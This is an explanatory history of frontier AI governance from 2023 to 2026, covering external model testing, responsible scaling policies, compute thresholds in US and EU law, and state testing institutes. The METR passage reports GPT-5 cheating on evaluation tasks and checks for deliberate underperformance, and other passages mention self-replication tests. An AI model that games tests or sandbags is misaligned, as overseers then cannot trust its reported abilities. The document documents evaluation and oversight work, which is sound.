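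Developers' answers to a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), suggest that practice varied widely. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. China's Zhipu AI said it had, and that the longest testing period was more than three weeks, but it would not name the testers and wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share the model. OpenAI said its longest testing period was more than two weeks. Its testers could use versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests, up to a limited number of queries.

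### Short windows and control over publication

The main complaint in 2025 was that testers had too little time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts an April Financial Times report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the change "reckless". These reports and OpenAI's survey answer can both be true, because the survey asked only about the longest period any one outsider had.

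METR confirmed part of the complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than in earlier tests and expected that more effort would have produced better performance from the model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

METR also had a broader objection that a longer window before release would not have resolved. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, had argued that testing before release was an inadequate framework for managing risk. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company's own staff may use it for months. Shevlane and colleagues had already proposed testing before internal use, but companies still timed their testing to product launches.

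Access improved for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI let some testers read the model's reasoning, which can reveal whether it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, a set of questions about whether anything could have made the test results misleading. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an automated review of the reasoning had caught the model cheating on many tasks and had helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to the checklist.

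OpenAI also kept control over what testers could publish about an unreleased model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes parts of OpenAI's contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI said it checks for confidential information and factual errors. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The communications team's involvement is harder to justify on grounds of confidentiality, because such a team has an interest in how the product looks.

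Lucas Sato, a METR employee, defended OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. Sato wrote that the cuts, which included details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check the omitted passages, but the reports disclosed the review.

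Money was a smaller problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and states that payment never depends on the results, though METR accepts nothing. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to invite it back, and the company can decline without giving a reason. No published case shows METR softening a finding to keep its access, though outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### A norm or a habit

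Outside testing would be an industry norm if companies expected it of one another and had to justify skipping it. By the end of 2025, OpenAI showed some signs of this. It had publicly defended the time it allowed for testing and explained its contract terms. Its critics could also cite a written promise and the longer period it had allowed for GPT-4.

Across the industry, outside testing was still closer to a habit than a requirement. METR's access had lapsed for more than a year while the White House commitments were in force, and no one faced a penalty. xAI, which had never signed the commitments, could report that it had commissioned no outside tests and keep releasing models. Even at OpenAI, the terms changed little at first. In June 2026, METR still needed the company's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to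 host resident evaluators.

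## 2023 to 2024: companies adopt if-then commitments

When ARC's evaluators tested GPT-4, nobody had agreed on what OpenAI would do if the model showed dangerous capabilities. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy saying which test results would require it to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write similar policies. All of these documents mention stopping, but they differ widely on when a company would have to stop.

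### From a test result to a pause

The general design appears in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the team published on 26 September 2023 under its old name, ARC Evals. ARC Evals wanted every RSP to cover five components:

- limits: the observations about a model that would make further development unsafe
- protections: the safeguards that the developer needs to contain the risk
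- evaluation: the procedure for catching early warning signs
- response: what the developer does if a model passes a limit before the safeguards are ready, including whether it will pause
- accountability: how outsiders can check and criticise what the developer does, and how it may change the policy

One of ARC Evals' examples was a language model that could help people make biological weapons. A few experts could probably make such weapons already, and the fear was that a model would give everyone else their expertise. Simeon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) quotes a possible limit, which a model would reach if it let most people with a life sciences degree do as well as unaided specialists with PhDs.

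If a developer's tests show that a model has reached this limit, the developer needs two safeguards. It must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, which may require monitoring, restrictions on use and training the model to refuse. It also needs security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because a thief with a copy could get around the other restrictions.

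A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop building models with this ability until its security is good enough. If it has both safeguards, it can continue development and sell the model, whose knowledge of biology may also be valuable in medicine.

Some capabilities would require protections that nobody knew how to build. ARC Evals thought a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if its model could cause human extinction or automate AI research.

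If a careful company paused development, a less careful competitor could take the lead. ARC Evals therefore suggested a clause that would let a developer continue if it believed its competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself. Admitting this would be embarrassing, but the company itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

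### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals' post. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

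Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra compute. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a test triggers at an effective compute of *T*, the dangerous level is then at 6*T*. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below *T* and takes the next just below 4*T*, which leaves a margin of

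6*T* ÷ 4*T* = 1.5.

Training can continue within that margin during testing. The calculation depends on the tests triggering where Anthropic intended, and the company acknowledged that nobody could yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

If a model crossed a test's threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could decide the test had been too strict, in which case it would write a new one and amend the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put in place the security measures it required. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

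Anthropic's exception for competitors was much narrower than the one ARC Evals proposed. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

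### Who had the idea first

Anthropic had announced its intention six months earlier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March. It planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, and to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. That is the basic idea of an if-then commitment, but Anthropic did not specify the capabilities or safeguards, so another company could not have adopted the statement as a policy.

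ARC Evals wrote only that it had been consulting several parties, and gave no dates for its own work. Its post linked to discussions of responsible scaling by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, so politicians were discussing the idea around the time the template appeared.

Anthropic published its policy before ARC Evals published its framework, but the policy describes its commitments as being in the spirit of that framework, which ARC Evals was developing with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic's announcement credits ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the content and design. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter, later METR's policy director, for help with framing and language.

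Anthropic's acknowledgement is fairly strong evidence that Christiano and ARC Evals originated the general template on which Anthropic based the first full policy. Companies seldom give away credit for an idea they could claim, although a link to an independent nonprofit also made the policy look more credible. The order of publication cannot settle who had the idea first. Anthropic's March sentence came before any public text from ARC Evals, but ARC was testing Claude at about that time, and the two organisations may have discussed the idea privately.

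### The British government's request

In September 2023, UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine subjects, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling".

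On the same day, the government published its own guide to what good answers might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. The guide also suggested that companies tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, which was not among ARC Evals' five components.

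According to the guide, six of its nine subjects were already covered by the commitments that many leading companies had made to the White House in July. Responsible capability scaling was not one of the six, so the British request asked for more than the American commitments had, though the government wrote that it was not mandating any combination of policies. In November, a minister told the House of Commons that responsible capability scaling was "a kind of smoke alarm" for AI developers, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records.

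Anthropic already had a policy to send, its RSP. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the government, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of that policy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Seoul

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025. The sixteen included Meta, Mistral and xAI, which were known for releasing models whose weights anyone can download. METR's *Common Elements*, written after the Seoul summit, still counted only three detailed policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

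In September 2024, Karnofsky compared those three policies in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment and quoted their main terms alongside those of the Seoul commitments.

| Component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Safety levels based on misuse and self-replication | Four levels, from low to critical, in each of four risk categories | "Critical capability levels", such as helping amateurs develop known biological threats | Each company sets its own, with input from trusted outsiders |
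| Protections | Specified for ASL-3 | Security in outline, with little detail on preventing misuse | A range of measures, not yet matched to capability levels | Each company explains how it will choose them |
| Evaluation | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic advance | Early-warning tests with a safety buffer | Companies check whether a model has crossed or is nearing a threshold |
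| Response | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold |
| Accountability | Board approves changes, and a named officer reports to it each quarter | Board sees reports, and outsiders audit results at intervals the company sets | No board or audit clause in Karnofsky's comparison | Frameworks due by 2025, with home governments consulted "as appropriate" |

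OpenAI's promise to stop was about as firm as Anthropic's, but OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. A model with "high" capabilities could therefore go on sale if the company judged that its safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium". This made the promise depend heavily on how well OpenAI could assess its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind's wording was weaker. If a model reached a warning level too early, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could do more testing instead of pausing. The company had also not yet said which safeguards each capability level required, and would decide case by case.

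The Seoul commitments spread the structure of an RSP to many more companies but left out most of the content that would have made it restrictive. Their wording seems the strictest of the four, because it rules out developing a model "at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, so a company that set its threshold very high could sign without expecting ever to stop development.

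### A rule that regulators could use

Karnofsky's paper also restated the idea so that it did not depend on any one company. He took the name "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper and argued that a regulator could enforce such commitments. He had helped METR develop RSPs in 2023, so he was partly assessing his own framework.

The paper gave a more exact version of the weapons example. Its "tripwire" was a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagined this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

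Nobody can run that experiment, because some participants might succeed. Karnofsky described several substitutes. One was an uplift study of the hardest laboratory steps, using a harmless organism. In another, volunteers would exchange messages with a human expert standing in for a future model, and researchers could turn the most useful exchanges into automated tests. The cheapest option, and the most common in 2024, was to ask a model questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score suggests that the model could not replace an expert, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could, because answering questions is far easier than guiding someone through the work.

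Karnofsky expected more voluntary commitments over the next year or two, followed by industry standards and outside audits. He thought regulation might be possible after about two years, once companies had learned which practices worked. He argued that regulation should eventually be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

Karnofsky also acknowledged the framework's limits. If-then commitments suit dangers that safeguards can prevent in advance, but are poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents. They are also difficult to apply to models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. He suggested that a developer might promise not to publish the weights of a model that crossed the tripwire, but left open whether the benefits of openness would sometimes outweigh the danger. The paper kept an "escape clause" concerning competitors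 and quoted METR's sample wording for it.

### The argument over pausing

That clause had already been part of a dispute in October 2023 among people who largely agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some supported a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) answered that anyone who wants a pause should say what would end it and try to get that condition written into RSPs. Hubinger was a researcher at Anthropic and disclosed that he had helped draft its policy.

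Hubinger's argument was largely political. Companies and governments give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might accept strict conditions on models that did not yet exist. Hubinger thought governments were good at forcing the rest to follow once most companies had signed up. The plan also needed a scientific advance, because nobody yet had reliable tests of a model's alignment. Hubinger wanted later policies to require developers to understand a model's inner workings before going further.

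Commenters on Hubinger's post worried that policymakers would get too favourable an impression of RSPs. One objected that tests can cover only problems somebody has thought of. Another defended the six-month pause, and Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it would last and whether it would ever end.

Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, published the most detailed criticism on 25 October. In ordinary risk management, a company first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk and reduces it to the accepted level. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage of at most once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the outside world,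 and Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

Campos called ARC Evals' exception for competitors the "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment, because every leading company believes it is more responsible than its rivals and so could find a reason to use the exception. Campos wanted companies to rename RSPs "voluntary safety commitments" and to state plainly that governments should not copy them. Campos also wanted independent experts to estimate figures such as the yearly chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model.

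The demand for numbers was reasonable but would have been hard to meet. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor because they understand how reactors fail, and Campos accepted that nobody understood AI models nearly so well. He based his own estimate, a 1% to 5% yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system, on asking forecasters and safety researchers he knew.

Someone replying to Campos agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but argued that the main question was whether adopting them would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano expected them to help, but would have "significant reservations" if they did not. Christiano also conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word, because even a tenfold cut in risk could leave a 1% chance of extinction.

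Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* that if the decision were his alone, the world would pause immediately. He described RSPs as a compromise that people who doubted the danger could also accept. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Campos replied that RSPs were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, and asked for a similar statement at the top of ARC Evals' post. On 26 October, ARC Evals edited the post to say that RSPs were not a substitute for regulation, because some readers feared that it presented them as one.

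By then, both sides agreed that voluntary policies would not be enough, and they differed mainly in their political forecasts. Hubinger correctly predicted that governments would build on the companies' policies, and several jurisdictions began to require safety frameworks in 2025. But the critics had good reason to doubt the promise to pause. As a later commenter on Hubinger's post noted, Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy revision that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

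The same discussion quotes an interview in which Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, said that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. That fairly describes ARC Evals' template, which had the exception for competitors from the start. It fits Anthropic's policy of September 2023 much less well, because that policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

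## 2023 to 2026: training compute becomes a trigger for legal duties

An if-then commitment binds only the company that makes it, and each company that made one chose its own thresholds. A law also has to reach companies without one, so it needs a criterion for which developers it covers. In October 2023, the United States became the first country to use training compute as that criterion. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a compute threshold one-tenth of the US level.

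### Why researchers favoured compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a law can require good security before training begins, before there is a model to steal. *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, by GovAI's Lennart Heim (2024), lists this as one of six advantages.

Compute also tracks capability, though only roughly. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until performance jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides gradual improvement. Either way,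 a developer cannot be sure from testing a small model what a much larger one will do, which is a reason to examine a model closely because of its compute alone.

Heim also argued that compute is hard to manipulate. A company might change a model's score on one benchmark without much affecting its general abilities, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model. Outsiders could also check a company's compute figure, since a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses without learning how the model works.

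For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. For each token, a parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

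6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

That is above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 42 trillion.

Most small developers stay below these thresholds because training is expensive. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each one. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their top speed, or 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per chip per hour. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million, or $10.4 million for the EU threshold. On the same assumptions,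 the 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $37 million.

At the time, very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

The figure also depends on what a developer counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final run of initial training. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A developer that used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for initial training and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the rest would exceed the EU threshold under the Act's method but not the usual one.

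### The duties in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was concerned with "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It left the Commerce Department to work out which models and computers met that description. In the meantime, reporting duties would apply to:

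- any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

A developer had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to share its red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on red teaming, those results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, a danger ARC had tested GPT-4 for. The owner of a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

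The cluster threshold complements the model threshold. A cluster with a top speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The government would therefore know about every place in the country where someone could, within about a month, train a model above the threshold.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised models need much less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used very little compared with leading language models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a more worrying case, in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. But a threshold for biological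 sequence data would probably not have covered MegaSyn, which designs chemical compounds. In April 2024, Heim knew of one model that appeared to exceed the biological threshold and none that exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting provisions did not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. The same part of the order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of cloud companies.

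A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than one hundred in all. Some of that work was still provisional, including the Commerce Department's detailed reporting rule, which it had published in September 2024 only as a proposal.

### RAND and the American number

Earlier in 2023, two RAND witnesses who had worked in the Biden White House recommended parts of this scheme to Congress. In April, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate subcommittee that the Defense Department could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In September, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave another subcommittee six recommendations (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023).

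| | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Biden administration, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a model | 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations" for training, or 100 billion parameters | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological-sequence models |
| Threshold for a cluster | 1,000 AI chips | 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second |
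| Main duties on developers | Report to the government | Secure the model and undergo independent assessment | Report on training, security and the company's own tests |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | None named | Defense Production Act |

Alstott suggested 10<sup>26</sup> almost six weeks before Biden signed the order, and described it as several times larger than any existing AI system. The order used the same number, which suggests borrowing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 had used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by outside estimates, so anyone who wanted a power of ten just above the leading model would have picked 10<sup>26</sup>. Matheny's earlier figure is hard to compare because his testimony did not define a bit operation. If it meant operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, as in US export rules for chips, then 10<sup>27</sup> would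 be about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ordinary operations on 16-bit numbers.

The shared legal basis is better evidence. Six months before the order, Matheny had recommended using the Defense Production Act to obtain reports on computing clusters and training runs, and the order used the act for the same purpose.

The order's definition of a dangerous model resembles a different source, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It names, in similar terms, three of the four dangerous capabilities listed in that paper, leaving out persuasive disinformation. Anderljung and colleagues had also suggested in print, before Alstott testified, that compute could help to identify frontier models.

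Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had also given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4 of the order, which contains the compute thresholds. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this account in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted. According to the letter, Politico's account mentioned a senior information scientist, and Alstott had used that title in September. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has said that Matheny personally had no role in writing the order.

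Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, was a hostile source who regarded the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. But RAND conceded in its reply that it had made recommendations, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the order's text RAND supplied.

Cruz also overstated the match by claiming that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine a frontier model before, during and after training, and suggested that the government could hold back an unsafe one. The order's reporting provisions contain neither measure. The order also covered fewer clusters than Alstott had proposed. At the chip speed in Clark's calculation, the order's cluster threshold equaled about 50,000 H100s, five times Alstott's figure.

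More documents appeared in April 2026, but they concern hiring. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under the Freedom of Information Act as showing that Matheny, while working in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that they had broken no laws or ethics rules, and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

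These records are evidence of personal connections between the White House and the think tanks, but they do not explain the thresholds. It is still unclear who put 10<sup>26</sup> into the draft. The order gives no reason for choosing 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models either, and neither RAND testimony mentions that figure.

### The EU's lower threshold

The AI Act was originally written to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. General-purpose models did not fit this design because one model can have thousands of uses. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) describes how lawmakers added separate rules for models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

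The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack and disclose its energy use. These duties go well beyond the reports that the American order required.

The two thresholds also had different targets. The American figure was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it was intended for models that did not yet exist, while the EU figure was about half of GPT-4's and covered both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from the start. That difference helps explain why the EU would want a lower number, but not who proposed 10<sup>25</sup>.

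A threshold near the training compute of 2023's leading models was bound to cover many more developers as they caught up. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The Act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

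Heim thought the mention of hardware was a mistake. A faster chip makes 10<sup>25</sup> operations cheaper, but it does not make a model trained with that many operations more capable. But cheaper computing does allow smaller companies to cross the threshold, which weakens the argument that a compute threshold spares them.

By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. They wanted a rebuttal mechanism too, which would let a developer argue that its model did not belong in the systemic-risk category. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

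More than eight months after that report, the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> in the coming months. The rules were due to become enforceable in August 2026, so Clark's prediction of two years earlier was close to coming true. The delay did let companies plan around a fixed number.

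### Revocation and the return of 10<sup>26</sup>

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later, he issued a new order directing officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This put unfinished work in doubt, including the Commerce Department's reporting rule.

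The federal threshold had lasted less than 15 months, and no publicly known model had crossed it. It could still have had an effect, because the order also covered companies that were only planning such a model. But there was little time to learn whether the reports were useful, or whether a company would try to stay just below 10<sup>26</sup> to avoid reporting.

The number remained in use in state legislation. In February 2024, California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a company fine-tuned somebody else's model using more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the bill treated the result as a new model. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

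California's frontier AI law of 2025 returned to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Biden's order and used the same unit, "integer or floating-point operations". The shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than the round number. New York's frontier AI law also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Both states kept the federal test for which developers are covered but attached their own duties to it, including published safety frameworks.

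### A failing proxy or a first filter

The main objection to all these thresholds is that a fixed amount of compute buys more capability every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Over three years, that makes four doublings, or a factor of 16. A developer could then match an older 10<sup>26</sup> model with

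10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

which is below even the EU threshold.

Work done after initial training widens the gap. Many techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost. Meyers and colleagues point to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They want the EU's AI Office to reconsider how it uses compute to trigger legal duties. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project but are not responsible for its conclusions.

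Heim, who later developed the argument with Leonie Koessler, accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but argued that it should only be a first filter. A regulator would examine any model that crossed the threshold and use the results to decide what to do next. Other laws would deal with harm from particular uses of AI. Heim also doubted that there was a better alternative, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and the quality of training data is hard to reduce to one number.

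This defence answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a closer look can clear them after some paperwork and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never get that closer look. The defence is therefore strongest for the largest new models, where an unfamiliar danger is likely to appear first. Two or three years later, a smaller company may reproduce the same ability with much less compute. Regulators might by then have learned to recognise and contain the danger, but only if they had used the time well.

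The filter idea also fits Biden's order better than the AI Act. The order required developers above the threshold to send reports, while the Act gives them the full set of systemic-risk duties, so including a harmless model imposes a greater burden. Raising the EU threshold would spare more of these models, as France and Germany wanted, but it would also exempt more efficient and possibly dangerous ones. Lowering it would have the opposite effects, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

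Several thresholds with different duties might work better than one. A developer just above the lowest threshold might have to report only a few test results, while one above the highest would face a full assessment. Separate thresholds for biology or other dangerous subjects, like the one in Biden's order, could catch some small specialised models. Regulators would still have to update them all, and the EU has found it difficult to update one.

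The other option is to measure capability directly. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to set a new federal threshold through classified tests of cyber capability, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Such capability is closer than training compute to the danger that worries officials, but nobody can test for it before a model exists.

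## 2023 to 2025: states set up AI testing institutes

To measure what AI models can do, a government needs skilled testers and access to the models. In 2023, most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. That autumn, Britain and the United States announced government testing institutes within a week of each other. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had called for a national AI laboratory in June, but by then the British government had already taken several of the main steps.

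### A taskforce for national capability

In December 2022, the AI Council, a group of experts who advised the British government, sent ministers a memo about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Council wanted Britain to build up its own capability in them. The government announced a taskforce on these models in March 2023.

The following month, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) listed seven functions that this national capability should serve. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what models could and could not do. Others included helping British companies grow and encouraging public services to use AI. The April briefing welcomed the taskforce, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce's creation. The December memo might have, but according to the Council's own summary, it asked for national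 capability in general, with no particular emphasis on testing.

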